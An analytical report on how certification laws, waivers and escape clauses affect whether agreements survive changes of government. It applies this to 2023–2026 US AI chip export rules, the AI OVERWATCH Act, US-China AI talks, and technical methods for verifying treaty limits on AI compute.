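A certificate is political when the result depends more on who signs it than on the evidence. One way to test for this is to compare two presidents' decisions on the same evidence. The Russian case came close to such a test. Officials under Clinton and Bush had similar doubts about Russia's chemical and biological weapons, yet Clinton certified Russia every year and Bush did not.

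Political motives can distort a decision to certify as well as a decision to refuse. A politically motivated certification is harder to notice, because the agreement continues.

The wording of certification laws explains part of the problem. Inspectors can't determine whether relief is "proportionate" or a government is "committed", but someone has to make such judgements, since even a proven violation may be too small to justify ending an agreement. The problem arises when a law combines facts and judgements in a single certification, because a refusal to certify then doesn't show which condition failed.

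A certification with more conditions is more likely to be refused, even when each condition is easy to meet. Congress attached eight conditions to one year's funding of oil for North Korea. If a country had a 95% chance of meeting each of eight independent conditions, it would meet all of them only 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Real conditions are seldom independent, so the figure is illustrative. Each extra condition still gives a president who dislikes the agreement another ground for refusing, and may leave a president who likes it unable to certify honestly.

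The consequences of refusing also affect what a president is willing to sign. Clinton had no waiver for Russia and good reason to give Moscow the benefit of the doubt, whereas Trump could refuse to certify Iran as a protest because refusing changed nothing immediately. If a law attaches severe consequences to a refusal, presidents may certify despite their doubts. A waiver that requires a written explanation eases this problem, because the president can admit that a condition has failed and still keep the agreement.

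The nuclear weapons review reduces these problems by separating the technical finding from the president's decision. But the laboratories receive billions of dollars for the research that replaces testing, so they are not neutral judges of whether that research is good enough. Red teams from other laboratories reduce this problem only partly, because they depend on the same budget.

### A condition for staying

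A simple condition describes the choice facing a new government. It stays in an agreement if

S ≥ L − C

where S is the value of staying, L is the value of the position it expects outside the agreement, and C is the cost of getting there. S includes the other side's restraint and any trade that depends on the deal. L might include freedom to build weapons, hopes of a better bargain or a campaign promise kept. C covers lost votes, legal delay, retaliation and the embarrassment of ending something that works.

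Suppose a new president puts S at 5, L at 8 and C at 4. Leaving is worth 8 − 4 = 4, which is less than S, so he stays. Now suppose the law lets him refuse a certificate without alleging a breach, and this reduces C, the political damage from leaving, to 2. Leaving is then worth 6, so he leaves even though the other country has done nothing different.

| Device | Term | Effect on an incoming government |
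|---|---|---|
| Inspections | S and C | Staying is safer, and a false accusation is harder to sustain |
| Factual certificate | C | Leaving a working agreement means contradicting the record; a proven breach makes leaving easier |
| Judgemental or broad certificate | C | Leaving is easier, because refusal needs no breach |
| Default that continues the agreement | C | Leaving takes a public act or a vote |
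| Short waiver of sanctions | C | Leaving takes only inaction |
| Waiver of a failed condition | S | Benefits continue when the president can't certify |
| Power to reinstate sanctions | S and L | Staying is safer, but a government that wants to leave can recover its old leverage |
| Notice period | C | Leaving takes longer |
| Domestic groups that gain | S and C | Staying is worth more, and leaving loses votes |

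A president could end China's trade status by sending no recommendation in June, so the legal part of C was tiny. S was large enough to make up for that because so many American companies depended on the trade. In 2018, by contrast, Trump saw little value in staying in the Iran deal and hoped restored sanctions would win a better one, and the waivers let him leave quickly.

Sometimes L matters most. In an interview for *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig says agreements on plutonium and similar materials succeeded mainly because neither party needed to make more plutonium. He gives less weight to verification or legal form. Four nuclear powers have likewise stopped producing such material for weapons without a treaty. An agreement of this kind looks durable only as long as nobody wants what it forbids.

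Notice periods usually raise C only modestly, though many treaties set long ones. Finke reports that a four-month period would rank at the 28th percentile among 86 international agreements.

The condition treats a government as one person with settled values, although Trump's advisers disagreed about Iran and Bush's disagreed about the Russian waiver. It can also become circular, since anyone can say afterwards that a government that left must have valued leaving more than staying. It helps only if someone estimates its terms beforehand, for example by counting the firms that would lose business or the votes needed to restore sanctions.

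It also describes only deliberate exits. Bush valued the Russian programme highly, but a missing certificate still interrupted it. A drafter has to guard against such accidents as well as hostile successors.

### How often to review

A four-year presidential term includes 16 quarterly reviews or four yearly ones. If each review carries an independent 3% risk that the agreement fails, the agreement has a 61% chance of surviving the term with quarterly reviews (0.97¹⁶) and an 89% chance with yearly ones (0.97⁴).

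The result changes if the risk comes from events that can happen at any time, such as wars, new intelligence or technical advances. A risk of 3% per quarter compounds to 11.5% per year whether or not anyone holds a review, so the agreement has a 61% chance of surviving the term under either timetable.

The 89% figure also assumes that a yearly review is no riskier than a quarterly one. It could well be riskier, because opponents can save their effort for one date. Finke similarly argues that fixed expiry dates could help outside groups coordinate pressure on governments. If the risk at each yearly review rose to 11.5%, the advantage over quarterly reviews would disappear.

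The Iran deal fits the assumption that each review carries a risk fairly well. Trump refused to certify the deal at a certification deadline and withdrew just before a waiver deadline, while Iran was still within the limits. The Russian freeze also began when a certificate fell due.

But the risks at successive deadlines were not independent in either case. The same president faced each deadline with much the same opinions, so the risk rose sharply when he took office and stayed high. In that situation, frequent reviews mainly bring the first dangerous date forward. Under the 90-day cycle, Trump faced his first Iran certification within three months of his inauguration. A yearly cycle might have postponed it for most of a year, though he could still have left the deal by refusing to renew the sanctions waivers.

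North Korea better fits the assumption that risk depends on elapsed time. Bush's refusal to certify did not stop the oil shipments, and the deal broke down when American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment, on a date unrelated to any certificate. Ageing warheads are another example, since plutonium ages at the same rate however often a laboratory reports on it. More frequent reports would find a defect sooner but wouldn't make one more likely.

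China's status is harder to classify because no renewal ever failed. Presidents renewed it 22 times from 1980 to 2001. If each renewal had carried a 3% risk of failure, the chance of all 22 succeeding would have been about 51%. The perfect record is therefore compatible with a risk high enough to worry someone building a factory.

Inspectors can work continuously even if politicians rarely have to certify compliance, which weakens the main argument for frequent review, that it catches violations early. The Iran deal already had continuous monitoring of enrichment plants, so little information would have been lost with a yearly certificate and an emergency report whenever inspectors found a serious breach. Yearly certification would also have given opponents fewer scheduled occasions to end the agreement.

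### What research finds about turnover and legal form

The American cases cannot show how often new governments abandon their predecessors' promises, because people remember the dramatic exits. In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied bilateral military alliances between 1919 and 2001. They collected data on leaders' domestic support and tested whether a state was more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled end date after a leader backed by different groups took power.

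A change in the leader's supporting coalition was associated with early termination in non-democracies but had no effect in democracies. This counts against the view that elections make democracies unreliable partners. It also suggests that Americans should worry about leadership turnover in Moscow or Beijing, which could bring a different coalition to power.

The finding may not fully apply to arms control or sanctions relief. Allies usually share an enemy, while the parties to the agreements in the table were often each other's main worry. Leeds and colleagues also studied early terminations, so a new government that waited for an alliance to expire would not count as breaking it. And individual exits, such as the American ones from the Paris Agreement, can still occur when the average effect is zero.

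An agreement's legal form might also make it harder to leave. The law professor Oona Hathaway (2008) argues that the United States should replace most Senate-approved treaties with agreements approved by statute, with majorities in both houses of Congress. Such an agreement can become enforceable in American courts in one step, whereas many treaties need further legislation. She also argues that the rules on withdrawing from these agreements are stricter, which would make it harder for one branch of government to undo them alone.

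Opinio Juris' *Reflections on Treaties' End* (2008) questions both advantages, mainly because a treaty might offer the same protections. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* sets out the mirror rule, which would give Congress a role in leaving both kinds of agreement. The rule would not have protected the Iran deal, which Congress never approved.

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), Nyarko found that Senate-approved treaties last longer than agreements approved by statute, which at first seems to contradict Hathaway. He estimated how long each kind stayed on the State Department's *Treaties in Force* list, using all 7,966 agreements that appeared there from 1982 to 2012. The difference remained after he controlled for the president, the subject, the partner country and divided government.

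Nyarko estimated that a typical treaty had a 15% chance of ending within the period, compared with 50% for a typical executive agreement. He could not directly separate executive agreements that Congress had authorised from those a president had made alone, so he assumed that up to a tenth of them, the shortest-lived ones, were of the second kind. When he left these out, treaties still lasted longer. He suspects that a president who makes the effort to win two-thirds of the Senate signals a serious commitment. The gap was somewhat wider when the president had little Senate support, but he calls this evidence preliminary.

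In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos objects that Nyarko counted planned endings as failures. Many executive agreements have short terms by design. For example, the United States made four food-sale agreements with Taiwan between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the goods and quantities as conditions changed. Each agreement disappeared from the list when it ended, but the cooperation continued.

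Her objection is convincing but limited. Among the 76 agreements in her random sample that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term, so the 50% figure can't be read as the chance that a new president will abandon an executive agreement. Hathaway may still be wrong, because short fixed terms can make executive agreements look fragile without proving that statutes make them hard to leave. A test would have to compare early exits from agreements of the same planned length.

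### Whether flexibility prolongs agreements

States rarely guard against withdrawal by removing every exit from an agreement. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical agreement has a fixed term and a withdrawal clause. More than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. The average agreement had no escape clause, which would let a member suspend its obligations for a while without leaving.

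A fixed term can help when nobody knows how the gains from an agreement will develop. The 1962 International Coffee Agreement divided exports into national quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could all accept quotas that would soon be renegotiated, and members changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first and last agreements, and the producers kept cooperating.

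*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) turned this reasoning into a formal model in which states learn from experience how an agreement divides the gains and can then renegotiate it. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found in a random sample of agreements that states use fixed terms more when uncertainty is high and less when a fixed term is burdensome. This is good evidence about why states choose end dates, but weaker evidence that end dates make cooperation last, because it does not compare the survival of similar agreements with and without them.

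*The Irreversibility Paradox* compares six arms control arrangements, including the Iran deal, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Biological Weapons Convention. It concludes that the treaties that lasted longer had withdrawal clauses or end dates, which also helped to win domestic support.

Six cases are weak support for that conclusion. By the article's own account, nearly all arms control treaties contain a withdrawal clause, often in identical words, so the clause can't explain why some treaties succeed and others fail. The missile treaty had a withdrawal clause and some of the most intrusive inspections of its time, and it ended in 2019 after Russia violated it. A treaty can also stay in force while a party violates it. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without formal verification, and President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that Moscow had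 secretly violated it from the start.

Trade agreements provide a more precise argument because many contain escape clauses. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) modelled two countries that gain from low tariffs but face unpredictable domestic pressure to raise them. In each period, a government can keep its promise, break it, or use an escape clause and accept a penalty.

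The effect of an escape clause depends on the penalty for using it. If the penalty is very low, governments use the clause constantly, and the agreement survives without achieving much. If it is too high, nobody uses the clause, and the agreement collapses at the first severe shock. A moderate penalty lets a government suspend compliance in a bad year and then return. In the model, the two countries choose a moderate penalty during negotiations. The clause also makes the original agreement easier to reach, because neither side is permanently bound to a bad division of the gains.

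World trade practice shows that governments prefer exits with lower penalties. Under the old trade rules, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or face retaliation, and governments used it only 150 times between 1950 and 1994. From 1970 onwards, they brought more than 2,000 cases under the less demanding rules against dumping, which means selling abroad at unfairly low prices. In the 1990s negotiators reduced the penalty for using the escape clause by barring retaliation for the first three years. This evidence doesn't show whether a moderate penalty makes the whole agreement last longer.

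American certification laws mostly made the consequences of refusing to certify too weak or too severe. Refusing to certify Iran had no legal consequences for the president, while refusing to certify Russia stopped work the president wanted to continue. The later waiver for Russia, which required a written explanation each year, came closest to a moderate consequence.

The argument that flexibility invites exit is strongest when a treaty's only flexibility is a way to leave. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mainly regulate how a single member leaves. None listed conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. A government that thinks the terms are out of date may then find withdrawal the clearest procedure available. When Trump asked for changes to the Iran deal in 2017, neither Congress nor the other parties had a quick way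 to negotiate them.

Even so, an escape clause would probably not have kept Trump in the deal. Rosendorff and Milner describe governments that want the agreement to continue but face temporary pressure at home. Trump objected to the deal's basic terms, including the expiry of its limits, and a year's suspension would not have changed them.

Rosendorff and Milner note that most arms control agreements lack escape clauses, and suggest that leaders face less domestic uncertainty over arms control than over trade. The fights over Iran and North Korea make this doubtful for agreements that offer money or sanctions relief in return for restraint. A better explanation may be that suspending some obligations does permanent damage. A country can raise a tariff for a year and lower it again, but one that spends a year developing better centrifuges keeps what it has learned. An escape clause in a weapons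 agreement would therefore be safer if it covered only obligations that a party can fully resume, such as payments or trade, and left the limits on weapons in force.

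## United States rules on AI compute through changes of government

The United States has never promised another country that it will limit AI compute. Since 2023 it has made several compute rules of its own, most of which did not last long. They give some idea of how well a promise to another country would survive a change of government.

Governments usually regulate chips because only a handful of companies can design and make advanced ones, so officials have few suppliers to watch. They regulate large training runs because few developers can afford them and because the compute used gives a rough early estimate of how capable a model will be.

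| Measure | Legal form | Start | How it ended or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | The next president revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| Worldwide licensing of advanced chips | Commerce Department regulation | 15 January 2025 | The department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule |
| Ban on selling Nvidia's H20 to China | Licence requirement | April 2025 | The same administration reversed it within months |
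| Presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China | Commerce Department regulation | Before 2025 | The Trump administration replaced it in January 2026 |

### The reporting duty and the worldwide chip rule

President Biden based his executive order's reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations) had to tell the government about the run, how it protected the finished model and what its safety tests had found. The order did not limit the size of any run.

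President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He did not have to show that the reports were useless or ask Congress, because Congress had allowed presidents to collect such information but had not required it. The sanctions waivers in the Iran deal had the same weakness, since a president could end them without Congress.

The Commerce Department published the worldwide chip rule five days before Biden left office and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips in most of the world and capped the number that many countries could buy. Two days before the deadline, the department said it would not enforce the rule. A former congressman who supports that decision writes in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the administration "stopped enforcing and moved to rescind" it. Formally repealing a regulation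 takes longer than ending enforcement, but companies could ignore the rule as soon as they knew nobody would enforce it.

### Nvidia's chips for China

*Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) traces how American policy on chip sales to China has changed several times under one president. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to fall just below the existing export limits. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced a ban on selling the H20 to China, then reversed the ban a few months later. In December it said it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200 and a comparable chip from AMD.

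A January 2026 Commerce Department rule put the December decision into effect. The default had been to refuse licences for these chips, but officials now judged each application separately. The rule limited total shipments of each chip to half its American sales, which would still have let China buy nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to the H200. According to Khawam, that was about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

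The January rule required exporters to certify, among other things, that their Chinese customers checked who was using the chips, to keep China's military from using them. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, saw "significant verification challenges" in this requirement, since a buyer can pass chips on once they are inside China. The exporter also profits from the sale it is certifying, which is a more direct conflict of interest than the American weapons laboratories face.

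*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but that none had shipped. This was partly because Beijing had told Chinese companies to pause their orders, either to protect domestic chipmakers or to press for better chips. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

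On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. The new rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, adds that data centres may also need a licence if they use their existing chips to supply a Chinese company with significant computing power.

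The policy has been more stable on Nvidia's best chips, which both Biden and Trump kept from China. The H200 remains the strongest Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. The restriction on any particular chip may still be temporary. Trump told Fox News in November that the United States could allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

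Money helps explain the reversals. American importers defended China's trade status for two decades because they profited from it, but the largest American chip seller profits from looser limits. Some AI developers oppose looser limits. Khawam notes that they compete with Chinese firms that would benefit from American hardware, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

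### How Congress would review chip exports

Members of both parties have responded by trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced their main proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, on 18 December 2025. Its review procedure closely resembles that of the Iran review act but applies to every licence.

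Under the House text, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), the Commerce Department would have to send two congressional committees each licence application for advanced chips at least 30 days before approving it. The rule would cover sales to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Maduro's Venezuela. With each application the department would certify three things:

- The licence has verifiable and enforceable safeguards to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support the other country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities.
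- The sale will not reduce the supply of chips to American buyers.
- The sale will not harm the American lead over that country in total installed computing power.

No official can verify what a buyer will do, so the first condition resembles the requirement that Russia be "committed" to arms control. The third condition is hard to meet literally because every chip sold to China adds to its computing power, so an official who wants to approve a sale would have to read the condition loosely.

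During the 30 days, Congress could block the licence by enacting a joint resolution. A simple majority could pass the resolution in the Senate, because the bill borrows a procedure for limiting debate there from a 1976 law on arms sales. The president could still veto it. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions to block arms sales under the 1976 law, and none has stopped a sale.

In arms sales, most of Congress's influence comes earlier. The State Department shows planned sales to the committees in confidence, and if a senior member objects, the department usually waits and negotiates. This is only a custom, and in February 2025 the Trump administration overrode such an objection to an $8 billion sale to Israel. Khawam doubts that the same custom would develop for chips while the president opposes the policy behind the review.

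Senators introduced a different version, U.S. Congress' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), on 30 April. It keeps the certification and the wait, which becomes 60 days for applications sent between 10 July and 7 September, the same dates as in the 2015 Iran act. But it contains no resolution of disapproval, so Congress would have to pass an ordinary law to block a licence. Instead, the Senate bill bans the strongest chips, as measured by the Commerce Department's performance score. Chips scoring 4,800 or more need review, and those scoring 21,000 or more can't be sold. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 are banned if they score 4,800 or more, which would prevent Nvidia from designing another chip to fit just under the ban.

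According to congress.wiki, a third proposal, from Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, would reverse the default by generally prohibiting a shipment of advanced chips to China until Congress passed a resolution allowing it.

| Proposal | If Congress does nothing | What it takes to change the result |
|---|---|---|
| House bill as introduced | The sale can go ahead after 30 days | A joint resolution, with two-thirds of each house if the president vetoes it |
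| Senate bill, chips such as the H200 | The sale can go ahead after 30 or 60 days | An ordinary law, which the president can also veto |
| Senate bill, stronger chips | No sale | A new law, or a later change to the technical limits |
| Krishnamoorthi's bill | No sale | A joint resolution approving the shipment |

Both versions of the AI OVERWATCH Act would also cancel existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration sends Congress a strategy on AI chips. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes the Senate bill, which he sponsors, as codifying Trump's January rule. The bill would write some of that policy into law, but it would also cancel any licences granted under the rule.

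Critics say that a statute would make a bad policy harder to correct. One of them, a former congressman writing in Townhall, voted in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as weapons for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects chip buyers to avoid American products too. He notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from about 300,000 a year earlier. That growth fits his argument, but Beijing was promoting domestic chips anyway, so the figures can't show how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

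### Where the bill stands

On 21 January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for an amended version of the act that combined the resolution of disapproval with a ban on the strongest chips. Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from that year's bill.

The Democrats' winning of both houses of Congress in November 2026 improved the act's chances. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House contributed provisions on overseas data centres without endorsing the package.

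Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval was needed agreed to include the act in the final defence bill. Two related measures go with it, one on tracking the location of exported chips and one on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and a president who wanted to stop the chip provisions would have to veto the whole package. But neither house had yet voted on the final version, and negotiators had not released its text, so it was unclear whether Congress would keep a special power to disapprove licences.

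Eastland says the ban would stop sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues call it permanent. Both could be right if the ban has no end date but officials can revise its technical limits after a fixed time. The original House bill set that time at 18 months after the strategy reaches Congress, and the Senate bill set it at 24.

The choice between an 18-month and a 24-month lock affects which president could relax the ban. If the administration sends its strategy early in 2027, an 18-month lock would end in the second half of 2028, while Trump is still in office. A 24-month lock would end around when his successor takes office. Under the Senate bill, the new administration would have to consult Congress and update the strategy before changing the limits, but it would not need a vote.

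The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto on a chip licence, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them. That is possible on an issue that divides Republicans, but it would be hard to repeat for each licence. Control of the committees will give the Democrats more immediate influence, and the committees' incoming leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the Commerce Department.

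### Laws elsewhere and the White House accord

The European Union has put a compute threshold into legislation. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The model's developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. Like the threshold in Biden's order, this one triggers duties without limiting the size of a training run. The Commission can adjust the threshold, but abolishing the duties would take a new law agreed by the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

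New York and Illinois have also passed laws on developers of the most advanced models. A new governor could enforce them less strictly but could not repeal them alone. Congress is the larger threat to state laws because it can override them. Representative Lori Trahan's revised outline for a federal safety law, published on 19 November, would let states keep rules at least as protective as the federal ones, according to Kasanmascheff.

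On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed a voluntary accord on internal safety controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, so a company can leave without breaking the law. The companies could also keep to it under a new president, but only while they saw an advantage in it.

### Talks between the United States and China

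Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to begin a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said they had settled on the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry instead announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents should trigger a warning or what should happen afterwards.

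Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to use their dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He did not propose a limit on compute. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

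The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The Chinese account was more general. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), China's state news agency reported Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Neither account mentions inspectors or any other way to check compliance.

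Chips remained a source of conflict. The new American rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day of the summit, and China threatened countermeasures. A trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

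Much of the present cooperation between the United States and China depends on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that the two countries would never have a problem while both men were "in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The next American president could drop the dialogue without breaking any treaty.

As of early December 2026, no states had a verified agreement limiting AI compute. The American export rules are not such an agreement, because China never accepted them and the United States can change them without China's consent.

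## What could be certified about compute and training runs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted treaty text for limits on AI compute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans until developers can build it safely. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist yet. But their draft sets numerical limits, so it gives a fair idea of what an official might one day have to certify.

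| Activity | Limit in the draft | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training | 10²² FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Keeping AI chips together | 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must be in a declared, monitored facility |

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban on training is strict, since developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Other proposals are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which include a threshold for a ban, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

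To certify compliance, an official would have to know where the large chip clusters are and what they are running. If the agreement also relied on tests of what models can do, the official would need to know that the reported results were genuine. Scher and Thiergart (2024) surveyed the possible evidence on all three points in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They assumed that the cheater would be a government prepared to spend billions of dollars.

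### Where the chips are

Under the draft, each government would register its clusters within 120 days, listing the location, type and number of chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would check a sample of the chips against the register, and cameras would show whether any left the building. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start on this almost immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

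A register covers only the chips that a government declares. New chips are fairly easy to follow from the factory, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make high-speed memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors would also need access to China's growing chip industry.

Chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It located buildings holding only 15 per cent of the total, but it searched only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

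Satellite images help identify the largest data centres. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One automated search of satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. The cooling units of a 1,000-chip facility look like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container. Electricity records have the same limits, and even a 10-megawatt load could belong to a factory or a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government is deliberately hiding it.

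The draft's limit of 16 chips is therefore about 600 times smaller than the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. Below 10,000 chips, inspectors would depend on sales records, whistleblowers and the domestic police, so they would need the help of the government they were checking.

The draft also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. But these need the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which draws on data from 33 arms control treaties, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari propose avoiding this problem by having unusual readings from monitoring equipment trigger an inspection automatically, without any state having to make an accusation.

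Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would send signed replies to servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. The weak point is the secret key that signs the replies, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that chips secure enough to resist a major power were at least two years away.

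This method would expose less than a detailed register, from which a rival could learn how much computing power a country has and where it is. Concentrating chips in declared facilities also makes them easier to disable. Scher and colleagues count that as an advantage if a member persistently breaks the agreement, but a military planner in the country under inspection would see the register as a list of targets.

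### What the chips are doing

A declared cluster could lawfully run existing models for customers all day, and inspectors would have to tell that apart from training a new one. The draft requires continuous verification on site and leaves the choice of methods to a technical body. If the available methods can't provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off and inspectors must verify that they stay off.

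| Evidence | Readiness | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Available now | Equipment, layout and working routines |
| Power and current readings | Laboratory tests | When the chips are busy, and with what kind of work |
| Records of use, with samples run again | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Code and data, if that data centre leaks |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Little, because inspectors need no code |
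| Secure processors attached to the chips | Years of development, by 2024 and 2025 estimates | Little, if the security holds |

The operator keeps records of what each chip did in each hour, and inspectors check samples by running the same work again. The operator doesn't have to account for every hour, as long as the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited run. A low threshold makes this very demanding. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 32 per cent of those chip-hours, but a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses only 0.32 per cent. To rule out the smaller run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the cluster's time.

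An operator might also rewrite its records of past work later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes to prevent this by recording a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving the data centre. If inspectors asked, the operator would have to show that the work it had declared matched the fingerprints. The inspectors would still have to decide whether that work was permitted.

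Power readings are less intrusive but less specific. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that total power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Finer measurements look more promising. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), Kimpson clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training he had hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

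According to Kimpson, detectors in two other 2026 studies learned from labelled examples of training and identified it with 97 and 98 per cent accuracy. They did much worse against some unfamiliar disguises, in one case catching only 43 per cent. His own detector avoids that problem but depends on a reference recording that is free of training. When he mixed training into the reference, the detector later missed hidden training without any warning. An official who relied on it could unknowingly sign a false certificate. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the reference recording at least as closely as the monitoring that follows.

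Kimpson tested a single chip running a small model, so it's unclear how the method would perform in a data centre. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 100,000 chips each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. They could perhaps investigate only when alarms occur on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips.

Limits on data flow would make large training runs impractical, because chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Engineers could, for example, give a group of 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising, though they warn that better methods for training across scattered sites could weaken it.

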